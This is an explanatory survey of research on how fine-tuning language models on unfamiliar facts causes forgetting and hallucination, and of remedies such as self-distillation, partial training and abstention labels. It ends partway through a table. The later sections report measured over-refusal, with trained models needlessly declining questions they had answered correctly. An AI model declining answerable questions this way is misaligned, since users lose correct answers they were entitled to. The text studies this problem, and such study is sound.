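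In 2026, Kaplan and colleagues studied why training on unknown facts causes a model to get known questions wrong, using the newer models Qwen 2.5 and Llama 3.1. They found that the damage depended heavily on what the new facts were about. Facts about invented places with city-like names did much more harm than facts about random identifiers, although the model learned both equally well. This counts against the explanation that the model picks up the habit of guessing that Schulman described, since they reasoned that any unknown facts would then do similar damage.

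They concluded that this was hard to reconcile with a purely behavioral explanation. That is reasonable for the errors they counted, but they counted errors only on questions that the model had reliably answered before fine-tuning. The blind-guess hypothesis predicts a change mainly on unfamiliar questions, so these results don't contradict it. A model could keep all the facts it knew before fine-tuning and still invent an answer to every question it had never been able to answer.

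### From trivia to real assistant training

Kang and colleagues' experiments were much simpler than the training of a real assistant. Each model learned a single task, such as answering trivia questions, and the researchers noted that it would be useful to extend the work to general-purpose prompts. In the multiple-choice experiment, half of the training examples were unfamiliar. The proportion is probably far smaller in a real SFT set. Only about one in eight of the customer prompts that OpenAI categorized for InstructGPT were open questions of fact, and GPT-3 could presumably answer some of those.

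The formula can't be used to measure how much this matters, because $P_{\text{unf}}$ depends on the mix of responses to unfamiliar questions but not on how many such questions there are. Fifty unfamiliar demonstrations and 50,000 would give the same blind guess if the proportions were the same, although a model would surely learn it better from 50,000. The formula also covers only wholly unfamiliar questions. Kang and colleagues acknowledged that many real questions are only partly familiar, as when a model knows who a person is but not when they were born.

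The results could also depend on the training method. The experiments used LoRA, which freezes the base model's weights and trains a small number of added ones. Some of Goldberg's readers had objected that a model whose weights can all change might simply learn the new facts, and the experiments don't test that directly.

A stronger test would start with a large, varied set of conversations like those used to train a real assistant. The developer would sample the base model to find which demonstrations go beyond its knowledge, then train one copy on everything and another without those demonstrations. To control for the amount of data, the developer would train a third copy with an equal number of randomly chosen demonstrations removed. All three copies would then answer closed-book questions that the base model never answers correctly, and the developer would count wrong answers and abstentions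 separately. Repeating the count after RL would show whether any difference remains.

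## Experiments on how learning new facts damages old ones

A model that reliably placed Milan in Italy before fine-tuning may place it in Greece after SFT on thousands of facts about places it had never come across. This is factual forgetting, a wrong answer to a question the model used to answer correctly. Researchers often call it hallucination, but it differs from inventing an answer to a question the model could never answer.

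### Varying the share of unknown examples

Gekhman and colleagues tested the conjecture that new facts in SFT teach a model to make things up. They fine-tuned PaLM 2-S on 6,142 questions from EntityQuestions in each run, and changed only the share of questions they had labeled Unknown with their sampling test. The questions covered 12 kinds of fact, such as where a person was born, and within each run every kind had the same share of Unknown questions. No subject or answer appeared in both the training and test questions, so the model had to answer the test questions from what it already knew.

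They trained each model for 50 epochs (passes over the data), by which point it reproduced every training answer. They also recorded its accuracy at early stopping, the epoch when it did best on a separate set of questions, usually between the fifth and the tenth.

Models trained on more unknown examples scored lower at every stage, and the gap widened with longer training. But a set with more unknown examples also had fewer known ones, which could have caused the drop. To test this, the researchers removed the unknown examples from each set and trained again on the rest. Removing them made almost no difference at early stopping, but after 50 epochs the models trained on the full sets did worse than those trained on the filtered sets, especially when the full set contained many unknown examples. Models trained on the filtered sets lost very little accuracy between early stopping and 50 epochs,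 which shows that longer training wasn't harmful by itself.

Models learn unknown examples much more slowly than known ones, which would explain why the damage appears late in training. At the early-stopping point, the model had learned most of the known examples but only a small fraction of the unknown ones, so most of the new facts had not yet had much effect. A developer can avoid most of the damage by stopping early, but this is harder with a varied SFT set because the best stopping point may differ from task to task.

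### Estimating the damage

Gekhman and colleagues fitted a straight line to the results from all their training sets and epochs:

$$\text{accuracy} = 36.9 + 7.3\,\frac{N_{\text{known}}}{N} - 8.3\,\frac{N_{\text{unknown}}}{N}$$

Here $N$ is the size of the training set, and $N_{\text{known}}$ and $N_{\text{unknown}}$ are the numbers of known and unknown examples the model has learned so far. In a set that is half known and half unknown, neither $N_{\text{known}}/N$ nor $N_{\text{unknown}}/N$ can exceed 0.5. Suppose that at early stopping the model has learned 90% of the known examples and 10% of the unknown ones.

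| Stage | Known fraction | Unknown fraction | Predicted accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early stopping | 0.45 | 0.05 | 36.9 + 3.3 − 0.4 = 39.8 |
| All examples learned | 0.50 | 0.50 | 36.9 + 3.7 − 4.2 = 36.4 |

The measured accuracies for the half-and-half set were 43.0% at early stopping and 38.8% after 50 epochs. The line's predictions are two or three points too low at both stages, but the predicted drop of 3.4 points is roughly right, compared with the measured 4.2. The line explained 86% of the variation in accuracy across the experiments.

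The damage also spread to seven kinds of question that weren't in the training data. For example, training on where places are located could make the model worse at naming an organization's founder. The effect on these questions was smaller, with a coefficient of −3.0 for unknown examples instead of −8.3. Gekhman and colleagues concluded that the model had probably learned a general behavior of giving answers that its knowledge didn't support, as Schulman had suggested.

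### Why the best-known facts make worse training data

The researchers tested whether the safest training set contains only facts the model always gets right, as we might expect if unknown examples do harm. They trained on one SliCK category at a time. The table shows accuracy at early stopping and after 50 epochs.

| Training examples | All test questions | HighlyKnown questions | MaybeKnown questions |
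|---|---|---|---|
| HighlyKnown | 40.5 → 40.0 | 98.7 → 98.4 | 60.1 → 58.8 |
| MaybeKnown | 43.6 → 43.2 | 98.4 → 97.5 | 69.9 → 68.2 |
| WeaklyKnown | 39.2 → 35.4 | 95.0 → 73.5 | 59.2 → 55.8 |
| Unknown | 37.5 → 25.8 | 95.6 → 55.8 | 52.9 → 36.6 |
| Natural mix of all four | 43.5 → 41.8 | 98.0 → 95.5 | 67.6 → 61.7 |

The forgetting was clearest in the model trained on Unknown examples. Its accuracy fell to 55.8% on HighlyKnown questions, which the base model had answered correctly with every prompt.

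MaybeKnown examples gave the best overall result because they raised scores on MaybeKnown questions by almost ten points and barely lowered them on HighlyKnown ones. This is probably because MaybeKnown examples, unlike HighlyKnown ones, give the model practice at producing facts it can recall only with some prompts.

Training only on HighlyKnown examples can make facts the model knows less well harder to recall. Kaplan and colleagues found that a small Qwen model answered about 15 to 17% of WeaklyKnown questions correctly before this training and only 4 to 5% after. A developer filtering an SFT set should therefore remove the unknown examples but keep the ones the model only partly knows.

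These results come from one model tested on a single task with short answers. Gekhman and colleagues noted that filtering still needs testing on long answers, where a single demonstration can contain many facts.

### Damage before the new facts sink in

It's hard to be sure what a model learned from the web, so some researchers invent the facts. *How do language models learn facts?* describes a model with 44 million parameters that learned fictional biographies of 64,000 people, each with six details such as a birthplace and an employer. When the researchers then fine-tuned it on biographies of new people, its performance on the original people collapsed within a few hundred steps, before it had learned much about the new ones. Mixing old biographies into the new data helped it recover but didn't prevent the initial drop.

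Fine-tuning on people already in the model's training data did no such damage. In one test, the model correctly recalled about half the details about 120,000 people who had appeared rarely in that data. Further training on them raised this to nearly 70%, so the harm came from adding new people.

The researchers looked for the cause in the attention layers, which move information between tokens, and the feed-forward layers, which process each token separately and store many of the model's facts. The attention patterns hardly changed during fine-tuning, and a tiny network without attention showed the same collapse when it learned new pairs of random vectors. The researchers therefore attributed the collapse to the feed-forward layers.

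Dang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding New-Knowledge-Induced Factual Hallucinations in LLMs*, used invented people with four details each: birth year, death year, university and major. They trained a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model on the details of 2,000 of them, then fine-tuned it for three epochs on questions. When all the questions about one detail, such as the major, concerned people who were not in the earlier training, the model's accuracy on that detail fell by more than half for people who were. Its accuracy also fell on the other three details and on questions about real entities from EntityQuestions.

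The researchers also replaced only some of the questions about one detail with unknown ones. When they kept the remaining known questions about that detail, accuracy fell slowly at first, but when they removed those questions, it fell sharply even with few unknown ones. Part of that difference may come from training on fewer known questions, but the result still suggests that the overall share of new facts is a poor measure of risk. It may also explain why Gekhman and colleagues found so little harm at early stopping. Their mixed sets included known examples of every kind of question, whereas the model they trained only on Unknown examples already scored six points lower at early stopping, at 37.5%, than the one trained on the natural mix.

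### Lost facts and lost access

Gekhman and colleagues counted a wrong answer as a hallucination whether the model had lost the fact or still stored it, and left it to later research to tell the two cases apart.

An experiment by Dang and colleagues suggests that old facts often remain stored in the model but become harder to access. They fine-tuned a model on facts it didn't know, then added a small amount of material it already knew at the end. With 20% known examples, accuracy came close to that of a model trained only on known ones. Mixing the same examples in throughout training worked less well. Accuracy improved even for kinds of detail that the added examples didn't cover. Since those examples didn't contain the test answers, the model must still have stored many of the answers.

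The researchers explained this by changes in the model's attention. Training on unknown facts shifted attention from the person's name in the question to the surrounding words, and training on known facts did the opposite. When they added a penalty for changing the output of the attention layers, the model forgot less. But on the EntityQuestions test, accuracy improved under this penalty even though attention to the name fell further, so attention to names can't be the whole explanation.

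They also tested which questions the damage spreads to. They trained the model on a reasoning task involving unknown facts, then tested it on variants with similar or different wording and the same or a different meaning.

| Wording | Meaning | Drop in accuracy (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Identical | Same | 25.6 |
| Similar | Same | 18.8 |
| Similar | Different | 16.6 |
| Different | Same | 6.7 |
| Different | Different | 5.9 |

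Similar wording mattered far more than similar meaning. This could help explain how damage spreads between unrelated facts, because questions in these collections often share a template.

### Three explanations for forgetting

Kaplan and colleagues first reproduced the forgetting with newer models. They trained a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen 2.5 model on 8,000 HighlyKnown and 8,000 Unknown questions, and tested it on other HighlyKnown questions. Accuracy on the test questions rose to 93% in the first epoch or two, as the model learned the format, and then fell by about 15 points as it learned the new facts. Without the Unknown examples, accuracy stayed near 96%. Two larger models, with 7 and 8 billion parameters, showed the same pattern with somewhat smaller drops.

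They then compared three explanations:

- Cloned behavior: the model picks up the guessing habit that Schulman described. Any unknown facts should then do similar damage.
- Limited capacity: new facts take up space and push out old ones. Damage should then be widespread and grow with the number of facts.
- Interference: new facts change the representations of similar old ones. Damage should then depend on how similar the new subjects are to the old.

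To separate these, they invented places and assigned each one a real country at random. Some had name-like keys made by recombining pieces of real place names, such as "Bergadena" from Bergamo and Pasadena. Others had random identifiers such as "Loc_fcfb46ee". The question was always which country the place was in, and the model learned all the new facts in both cases.

With a million new facts, accuracy on real places fell by 39 points for the name-like keys. For the random identifiers, it fell by at most 4 points at every scale from a thousand to a million facts. Replacing the real countries with invented ones made almost no difference, so the damage depended on the name of the place, not the answer.

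The researchers also made intermediate names by replacing one or two pieces of each name-like key with pieces of identifiers. Before fine-tuning, they used cosine similarity (1 for vectors that point the same way, 0 for perpendicular ones) to compare the model's representation of each kind of name with its representations of real cities. They then trained the model on 10,000 facts of each kind.

| Type of name | Similarity to real cities | Drop in accuracy (points) |
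|---|---|---|
| Random identifier | 0.45 | 2.1 |
| Two pieces replaced | 0.58 | 3.8 |
| One piece replaced | 0.64 | 7.2 |
| Name-like | 0.71 | 10.3 |

The drop grew with each step in similarity. Because the researchers had measured the similarity beforehand, fine-tuning can't have created it.

### How one new fact can displace another

Kaplan and colleagues explained this pattern by treating the model's store of facts as an associative memory. Each place $x$ has a key $k_x$, the vector that represents it inside the model, and each country $y$ has an output direction $u_y$. If $f(x)$ is the correct country for $x$, the memory is a matrix that adds up all the stored pairs, and the score for country $y$ comes from multiplying that matrix by the key:

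$$W = \sum_x u_{f(x)}\, k_x^\top, \qquad s_y(x) = u_y^\top W k_x$$

The model answers with the highest-scoring country. Real keys overlap, so the facts stored for other places also contribute a little to the score. If all the keys were perpendicular, each place would retrieve only its own country.

Now suppose SFT adds a new place $j$ with answer $a$. One training step with learning rate $\eta$ changes the matrix by

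$$\Delta W = \eta\,(u_a - \bar{u})\,k_j^\top$$

where $\bar{u}$ is the average output direction, weighted by the probabilities the model currently gives to the countries. To find the effect on an old place $h$, we multiply by its key:

$$\Delta s_y(h) = \eta\, u_y^\top(u_a - \bar{u}) \times k_j^\top k_h$$

The last factor, the overlap between the two keys, determines how much of the change meant for the new place also reaches the old one.

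For example, suppose Milan's score is 5 for Italy and 4 for Greece, and learning "Bergadena is in Greece" raises Bergadena's score for Greece by 2. If the keys have length 1 and an overlap of 0.7, Milan's score for Greece rises by 1.4 to 5.4, so the model answers Greece. With an overlap of 0.1, it rises only to 4.2, and the model still answers Italy. These numbers are invented, and the example leaves out any change in Italy's score.

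With thousands of new places, Milan gets pushed toward many countries at once, and the pushes partly cancel. What remains acts like random noise, and its size depends on the sum of the squared overlaps, $S$:

$$P(\text{forget } h) \approx g\!\left(\frac{m}{\eta\sqrt{S/d}}\right), \qquad S = \sum_j (k_j^\top k_h)^2$$

Here $m$ is the old answer's lead over its closest rival (1 for Milan), $d$ is the number of dimensions and $g$ is a decreasing function. Forgetting is therefore more likely with more new facts, greater overlap or a smaller lead. The effect of a smaller lead fits their finding that MaybeKnown facts, which probably have smaller leads, lost about 21 points in the same small model.

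The account is a simplification, and the researchers use it only to predict which conditions cause more forgetting. Even for that purpose, inserting the measured similarities gives the wrong answer. If every overlap is $\rho$ and there are $M$ new facts, the noise grows with $\rho\sqrt{M}$, which is 0.45 × 1,000 = 450 for a million random identifiers and 0.71 × 100 = 71 for 10,000 name-like keys. The identifiers should therefore have caused more forgetting, but they caused at most 4 points, compared with 10.3 for the name-like keys. One possible reason is that the similarity of 0.45 mostly reflects features unrelated to places, so the relevant overlap is much smaller.

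The derivation also assumes that the keys stay fixed during training, but the researchers found that they move. They measured the movement as one minus the cosine similarity between a middle layer's representations of real places before and after fine-tuning. It rose to about 0.05 with both kinds of key as the model learned the format, then stayed there for random identifiers but reached about 0.11 for name-like keys. The equations don't include this movement, but it is further evidence for interference.

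### How much this counts against cloned behavior

The model stored all one million random identifiers and lost at most a few points on real places. It therefore had room for at least that many new facts, which is strong evidence against the simple capacity explanation.

The evidence against cloned behavior is weaker, because a habit of guessing may not spread equally from every unknown fact. A model could learn to guess a country when a name looks like a city, and to respond differently to strings beginning with "Loc_". That habit would also do more damage to the model's knowledge of real cities when the training names resemble them. The shifts in the model's representations favor interference, but they don't rule out such a habit, because learning one would change representations too.

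The experiment also used only one kind of question, so it doesn't explain why Gekhman and colleagues found damage on kinds of question absent from training. That damage was their main reason for suspecting a general habit.

These tests also leave out questions the base model could never answer, so they can't settle whether SFT teaches a model to guess on those. This is an inference from how Kaplan and colleagues score answers, since they don't discuss what their scoring means for Schulman's argument. Suppose two fine-tuned models each get 95 out of 100 previously known questions right. On another 100 questions that the base model could never answer, one gives 100 false answers and the other says "I don't know" every time. Both models would have the same forgetting score.

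Gekhman and colleagues included Unknown questions in their tests but counted only correct answers, so a false answer and an abstention would both have scored zero.

They also tried replacing the answers to unknown training questions with "I don't know". With this change, accuracy on the questions the model still answered stayed at 61.8% from early stopping to 50 epochs. The result doesn't settle the dispute, because the replacement removes both the new facts and the examples of answering without knowledge.

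### Training only part of the model

A developer who wants the model to learn a format but no new facts can freeze the parts that would store those facts. Kaplan and colleagues tried this on their 1.5-billion-parameter model.

| Parts trained | Accuracy on new facts | Accuracy on held-out known facts |
|---|---|---|
| Attention layers | 1.0% | 93.1% |
| Feed-forward layers | 94.1% | 78.2% |
| All | 94.6% | 78.0% |
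| All, with known examples only | Not applicable | 95.8% |

Training only the attention layers prevented nearly all the forgetting because the model learned almost none of the new facts. Training smaller parts of the feed-forward layers gave results in between, with more forgetting when the model learned more. In the larger models, the attention layers could still learn enough new facts to cause forgetting, so the researchers had to train only one component of those layers.

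This remedy probably doesn't stop the model from guessing. The attention-only model kept its old facts, but it got 99% of the unknown training questions wrong, and none of its demonstrations contained an abstention, so it was presumably still inventing answers to most of those questions.

### Staying close to an earlier copy

Self-distillation lets a model learn new facts while protecting old ones. The researchers trained the model for one epoch on known examples, so that it learned the format, and saved a frozen copy. They then continued training on known and unknown examples together, with a penalty for moving away from the copy's output probabilities:

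$$L(\theta) = L_{\text{SFT}}(\theta) + \lambda\,\tau^2\,\text{KL}\!\left(p_{\text{copy}}^{(\tau)} \,\|\, p_\theta^{(\tau)}\right)$$

The penalty, weighted by $\lambda$, is the Kullback–Leibler divergence averaged over tokens. The temperature $\tau$ sharpens or flattens both distributions before the comparison. The researchers mostly used $\lambda = 1$ and $\tau = 0.5$.

A model can learn a fact while staying close to a copy that doesn't know it. For a single token with $\lambda$ and $\tau$ both equal to 1, the loss is smallest when the model's distribution is halfway between the demonstrator's answer and the copy's distribution. Suppose the demonstrator's answer for Bergadena is Greece, and the copy gives Italy a probability of 0.6, Spain 0.3 and Greece 0.1. The loss is then smallest when the model gives Italy 0.3, Spain 0.15 and Greece 0.55. Greece becomes the most likely answer without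 its probability going all the way to 1, as it would in ordinary SFT.

With self-distillation, accuracy on held-out facts fell about 2 points from its peak, compared with about 15 for ordinary SFT. The model still learned 93.4% of the new facts. Methods that limited changes to the weights left held-out accuracy between 80 and 84%, compared with 91% for self-distillation.

In a separate test with 10,000 name-like keys, the researchers applied the penalty only to the 76 tokens to which the copy gave the highest probability at each position. This cut forgetting from about 10 points to 3, while applying it to 76 random tokens didn't help. The benefit came from preserving the relative probabilities of plausible answers, which fits the idea that forgetting happens when one country's probability overtakes another's.

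### A test on ordinary instructions

Real SFT data rarely consists of thousands of isolated facts, so Kaplan and colleagues also trained the small Qwen model on 15,000 of Alpaca's model-written examples. They tested its memory on 229 factual questions it had reliably answered before. For 200 instructions, they also recorded how often another model preferred the fine-tuned model's response over a reference answer.

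| Training | Responses preferred | Factual accuracy at the end |
|---|---|---|
| None | 38.8% | 82.0% |
| Ordinary SFT | 50.5% | 79.5% |
| Self-distillation | 52.3% | 85.2% |
| Attention layers only | 47.2% | 86.0% |

Both remedies preserved more factual knowledge than ordinary SFT, and self-distillation did so with no apparent loss in response quality. The differences are small, though. The 1.8-point gap between self-distillation and ordinary SFT could be noise, since repeated tests of the untrained model gave preference rates from 37.8% to 39.8%.

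The researchers report that ordinary SFT reduced factual accuracy by 7.4 points, but they measured this from the highest score any of the three runs reached. Accuracy fell only 2.6 points, or about six questions, from the model's starting score. The highest score, 86.9%, came from ordinary SFT after three epochs. By the fourth epoch, which the researchers selected because its responses were the best, factual accuracy had fallen to 80.3%. A developer who stops training when responses look best could therefore miss the point where factual accuracy is highest.

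## Rewriting demonstrations to match what the model knows

If a model can't say where Benedict is, a developer can leave that question out of the training data, but then the model gets no example of what to do when it lacks an answer. The developer can instead change the reply to "I don't know", to the original answer with a statement of uncertainty, or to an answer the model wrote itself. Training still uses the ordinary SFT loss, so most of the work is deciding which replies to change.

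### Choosing which replies to change

Developers usually sample some of the model's answers to each training question and compare them with a reference answer. They then keep, drop or rewrite the demonstration. The table below shows invented results for ten sampled answers to each question, plus one more from a separate try.

| Question | Correct out of 10 | Separate try | Drop if never correct | Rewrite if the separate try is wrong | Rewrite if fewer than 5 are correct |
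|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| What is the capital of Australia? | 10 | Right | Keep | Keep | Keep |
| Who founded Science of Mind? | 9 | Right | Keep | Keep | Keep |
| Who designed Canberra? | 6 | Wrong | Keep | Rewrite | Keep |
| What is the capital of Toledo District? | 5 | Right | Keep | Keep | Keep |
| What is the spin-off film about Han Solo called? | 4 | Right | Keep | Keep | Rewrite |
| Which company makes the Volvo B58? | 2 | Wrong | Keep | Rewrite | Rewrite |
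| Who was the tenth king of Nepal? | 1 | Wrong | Keep | Rewrite | Rewrite |
| What kind of work does Scott McGrew do? | 1 | Wrong | Keep | Rewrite | Rewrite |
| Where is Benedict located? | 0 | Wrong | Drop | Rewrite | Rewrite |
| Where was Blaine Willenborg born? | 0 | Wrong | Drop | Rewrite | Rewrite |

The two rewriting rules each change six replies, but they differ on Canberra and the Han Solo film. Sampling one answer takes little compute, but the result is close to a coin toss on questions the model gets right about half the time. Ten samples are more reliable but still noisy. If the model answers a question correctly 40% of the time, it will get five or more of the ten right about 37% of the time.

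The right cut-off depends on how much harm a wrong answer does. Suppose a correct answer earns 1 point, a wrong one costs $c$ points and an abstention earns nothing. A model with probability $p$ of being right should answer when

$$p - c(1-p) > 0, \quad \text{or} \quad p > \frac{c}{1+c}$$

A cut-off of one half is therefore right only if a wrong answer does as much harm as a correct answer does good. If the harm is three times the benefit, the cut-off should be 0.75, and the developer should also rewrite the replies about Canberra and Toledo District.

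### Training a model to express doubt

*R-Tuning* (Zhang, Diao and colleagues, 2023), an early version of this remedy, gives the pre-trained model one try at each question. It labels the question certain if the model's answer matches the reference, and uncertain otherwise. In the main version, every demonstration keeps the correct answer, then asks whether that answer is accurate and ends with "I am sure" or "I am unsure" according to the label. The model still trains on facts it doesn't know, so this version probably carries the same risk of factual forgetting as ordinary SFT.

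The researchers ranked the model's answers by its confidence and scored how well the ranking put right answers ahead of wrong ones. On MMLU, a 13-billion-parameter LLaMA model scored 68.9, compared with 51.9 after ordinary SFT. The 7-billion-parameter model barely improved, from 58.2 to 59.1. On ParaRel, a set of short factual questions, the smaller model's score fell from 78.1 to 74.6 for kinds of question absent from training.

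Another version needs no reference answers to decide which questions are uncertain. It asks the model each question ten times and marks the half of the questions with the most varied answers as uncertain. In tests, this often worked as well or better. But if the model gives the same wrong answer all ten times, the method would mark that question as certain.

In *Alignment for Honesty*, Yang, Chern and colleagues (2023) used repeated samples instead. They trained Llama 2 chat models on 8,000 TriviaQA questions. In the simplest version, the training target was one of the model's own correct answers if enough of its samples were correct, and otherwise an apology for not knowing. Another version added the measured confidence to those answers, with phrases such as "I'm about 90% confident".

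A third version turned every sample into a separate training example. If nine out of ten sampled answers to a question were correct, the training data contained nine correct answers and one abstention. A model that imitated this data perfectly would abstain on the question 10% of the time, matching the error rate in the samples.

More recent work drops the division into known and unknown questions. *Annotation-Efficient Universal Honesty Alignment* (2025) defines the goal as a stated confidence equal to the model's expected accuracy on a question, which is estimated by sampling. For the Canberra question in the table, the target is 60%. The developer no longer has to choose a cut-off, and users can decide how much risk to accept. But the simpler known/unknown labels are still in use. *Do Retrieval Augmented Language Models Know When They Don't Know?* (2025) cites R-Tuning's broad adoption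 as a reason to apply it to models that receive search results.

### How many correct answers abstention costs

A model that declines every question never gives a false answer, so a lower error rate alone isn't evidence that the training worked. Yang and colleagues measured needless abstention, called over-refusal, as the share of previously correct answers that the model replaced with an abstention. Their prudence score measures how often the trained model abstains on questions that it failed to answer correctly both before and after training. In one reported result, the version that expressed confidence in words had an over-refusal rate of 10.7% and a prudence score of 58.9%, so it still gave wrong answers to about four in ten of the questions it couldn't answer.

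R-Tuning tested a variant that replaced uncertain answers with phrases such as "It is not known", and on ParaRel this reduced both wrong and correct answers. The 7-billion-parameter LLaMA model answered 44.1% of the questions and got 86.0% of those right. After ordinary SFT, it answered every question and got 63.7% right. As a share of all questions, wrong answers fell from 36.3% with ordinary SFT to 6.2% with the variant, and correct answers fell from 63.7% to 37.9%.

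*Utilize the Flow before Stepping into the Same River Twice* (Zhu, Ma and colleagues, 2024) compared several approaches on the 8-billion-parameter chat version of Llama 3. The table shows the results per 100 TriviaQA questions. The model abstained on the questions not counted in the table. The last two columns apply the scoring rule above.

| Method | Correct | Wrong | Abstained | Score if a wrong answer costs 1 | Score if a wrong answer costs 2 |
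|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No further training | 66.8 | 33.2 | 0.0 | 33.6 | 0.4 |
| Prompt that allows "I don't know" | 53.9 | 20.8 | 25.3 | 33.1 | 12.3 |
| Ordinary SFT | 55.0 | 38.1 | 6.9 | 16.9 | −21.2 |
| SFT with "I don't know" on unknown questions | 45.4 | 13.2 | 41.4 | 32.2 | 19.0 |
| The researchers' refined version, CRaFT | 43.5 | 10.9 | 45.6 | 32.6 | 21.7 |

If the penalty for a wrong answer is 1 point, all the methods except ordinary SFT score about the same, and the best choice is to leave the model unchanged. If the penalty is 2 points, rewriting the unknown replies is clearly worthwhile.

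Compared with the untrained model, the model trained on rewritten replies gave 20.0 fewer wrong answers and 21.4 fewer correct ones. Abstaining at random would have lost about two correct answers for every wrong one avoided, so the model was only modestly selective. Compared with ordinary SFT, it gave 24.9 fewer wrong answers and only 9.6 fewer correct ones. Fine-tuning itself, rather than abstention, therefore probably caused some of the loss of correct answers relative to the untrained model.

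The training mix may also have encouraged over-refusal. Both versions with rewritten replies had four "I don't know" examples for every ordinary answer. A different ratio might produce a different trade-off.

Zhu and colleagues designed CRaFT to reduce over-refusal, but on MMLU it abstained on 37.1% of questions, compared with 14.5% for the simple version. Correct answers fell from 63.9% to 53.3%. Wrong answers fell further, from 21.6% to 9.6%, so CRaFT is still the better choice if avoiding a wrong answer matters at least as much as giving a correct one.

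The researchers' own score is similar to the one in the last column, but its penalty for a wrong answer is the untrained model's ratio of correct answers to wrong ones. That ratio is about 2 on TriviaQA but only 0.68 on Natural Questions, which the researchers used to test the models on questions from a new source. The score therefore penalizes each error least where the untrained model makes the most of them. By this score, the prompt beat rewriting on Natural Questions, 5.0 to −0.1. If the penalty is 2 points on both tests, rewriting scores higher on both.

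### What the model learns to decline

A model trained on these labels could learn to recognize when it lacks an answer. It could also learn to say "I don't know" whenever it sees certain topics, phrases or unusual names. Either would lower the training loss if the model knows little about those topics.

R-Tuning's ParaRel results suggest that some of this happens. The researchers trained on 15 kinds of fact and tested on those and 16 others. They also reported the pre-trained model's accuracy on the questions that the fine-tuned model answered. From this we can work out how many questions the pre-trained model got right but the fine-tuned model declined to answer.

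On the familiar kinds of fact, the pre-trained 7-billion-parameter model answered 37.8% of all questions correctly. The fine-tuned model answered 44.1% of the questions, and the pre-trained model had been right on 72.2% of those, or 31.9% of all questions. The fine-tuned model therefore declined 5.9% of all questions that the pre-trained model had got right, about 16% of the pre-trained model's correct answers.

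| Model | Correct answers declined, kinds of fact in training | Correct answers declined, other kinds |
|---|---|---|
| OpenLLaMA, 3 billion | 12% | 37% |
| LLaMA, 7 billion | 16% | 49% |
| LLaMA, 13 billion | 17% | 40% |

Needless abstention was more than twice as common on new kinds of fact for all three models. The pre-trained models may have guessed some of those answers correctly, so some of the abstentions may not have been mistakes. Guessing matters even more on MMLU, where the pre-trained 7-billion-parameter model's accuracy was only 26.8%, barely above chance. The fine-tuned version declined to answer about 85% of the questions that the pre-trained model had got right.

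Zhang and colleagues also tested their models on questions with no answer, such as why mice can catch cats, or how long a made-up creature called a Leogoteo lives in the wild. The 7-billion-parameter model trained with the main version of their method declined between 95% and 99% of these, depending on the test. After ordinary SFT, it declined between 18% and 35%, even though the prompt allowed it to decline. But a model that declined every question with a strange name or premise would also do well. To rule that out, the researchers would need to test answerable questions with equally strange wording.

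The labels can make it hard for a model to learn when to say it doesn't know. A model may know where one minor tennis player was born but not where another was, so two almost identical questions get opposite labels, one an answer and the other a refusal. Zhu and colleagues compared the model's internal representations of questions and found many such pairs with a cosine similarity above 0.97. They argue that these conflicts lead the model to decline both questions.

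CRaFT tries to avoid this by keeping only the clearest cases. It measures how similar the model's sampled answers to each question are. Among the questions the model usually gets right, it keeps those with the most consistent answers, and among those it usually gets wrong, it keeps those with the least consistent answers. This reduced the number of conflicting pairs. But it also leaves out many questions on which the model is consistently wrong, so the training data has fewer examples of abstaining when the model is confidently mistaken.

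### Letting the model write the answers

A short question usually needs one fact, so a developer can label it known or unknown. A biography may contain dozens of claims, and the model may know only some of them. Replacing the whole biography with "I don't know" would discard the claims the model knows, while keeping a human-written biography would train the model on claims it doesn't know.

Lin, Gao and colleagues (2024), in *FLAME*, avoided this choice by having the model write its own demonstrations, reasoning that it would then train only on information it already had. In their first test, they trained two copies of the 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 base model on 500 biographies each. One copy trained on biographies the base model had written from memory, and the other on biographies it had written with the help of retrieved text. Each copy then wrote biographies of 183 other people, and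 an automated checker counted the true and false claims.

| Source of biographies | True claims per biography | False claims per biography | Factuality score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base model from memory | 14.4 | 22.0 | 39.1 |
| Base model with retrieved text | 18.6 | 15.9 | 55.4 |
| Model trained on biographies written from memory | 13.4 | 21.8 | 37.9 |
| Model trained on biographies written with retrieved text | 13.5 | 23.7 | 35.7 |

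The demonstrations written with retrieved text were much more accurate, but the model trained on them was less accurate. It made about as many true claims as the other trained model, but about two more false ones per biography. We would expect this if the model had copied the amount of detail without learning the facts behind it. The test is also a more direct one of knowledge mismatch than most, because the same model wrote both sets of demonstrations. However, the difference is small, and the test covers only one kind of writing.

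The main weakness of self-written demonstrations is that they contain the model's own errors. In the table, the base model made 22.0 false claims per biography, and training on its own biographies reduced this only to 21.8. To remove those errors, a developer has to check the answers before training on them. Yang and colleagues did this for short questions by using only the model's correct answers as demonstrations, but checking a biography takes much longer.

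To train a general assistant, Lin and colleagues started with 3,200 instructions and human-written responses from OpenAssistant. They used a model to identify the instructions that needed a factual answer. For each of these, they gave the 70-billion-parameter Llama 2 base model five similar instructions with their human responses, then had it generate ten new responses. They kept the human responses for the rest, such as a request for a story about a pig who goes to the moon.

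The model can sort prompts incorrectly. For example, it classified "Can you tell me a bit about what has gone into your creation?" as not needing a factual answer, though a good reply would include facts about the assistant's development. A human-written reply could easily contain details the model didn't know.

The complete method raised the factuality score for biographies by 5.6 points compared with the standard recipe. On general instructions, an automated judge preferred its responses 51.2% of the time. The method also included a second stage of training on preferences between the model's responses, with a separate reward for factual accuracy, so the whole gain in factuality can't be credited to the self-written demonstrations.

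Meta's 2024 report on Llama 3 describes a related method. The developers had the model write factual questions about passages from its pre-training data, sampled its answers and used the model to judge them against the passages. If the answers were consistently informative but wrong, they trained the model to decline the question. Because the model had already trained on these passages, it probably still stored some of the facts it failed to recall. Training it to decline those questions could make the facts even harder to recall.

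### Labels that go out of date

Developers usually label the questions before fine-tuning, but fine-tuning changes what the model can answer. A demonstration may then train the model to say "I don't know" after it has become able to answer correctly.

Zhu and colleagues measured this by fine-tuning a model on examples it already knew well and then retesting it. On MMLU, 69% of the questions with an initial score below 0.5 improved. The score was the probability the model gave to the correct letter, so even a rise from 0.30 to 0.31 counted as an improvement. On TriviaQA, where the score was the share of ten sampled answers that were correct, between 12% and 23% improved. CRaFT removes questions that improve in this trial run instead of labeling them "I don't know".

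Li, Fu and colleagues (2024) made a more informative measurement in *Gradual Learning*. They sorted about 169,000 factual questions into the four SliCK categories, trained two models only on their MaybeKnown questions, and then sorted all the questions again. The table shows how many of the other questions had moved up to MaybeKnown or HighlyKnown.

| Category before training | Qwen2, 7 billion | Llama 3, 8 billion |
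|---|---|---|
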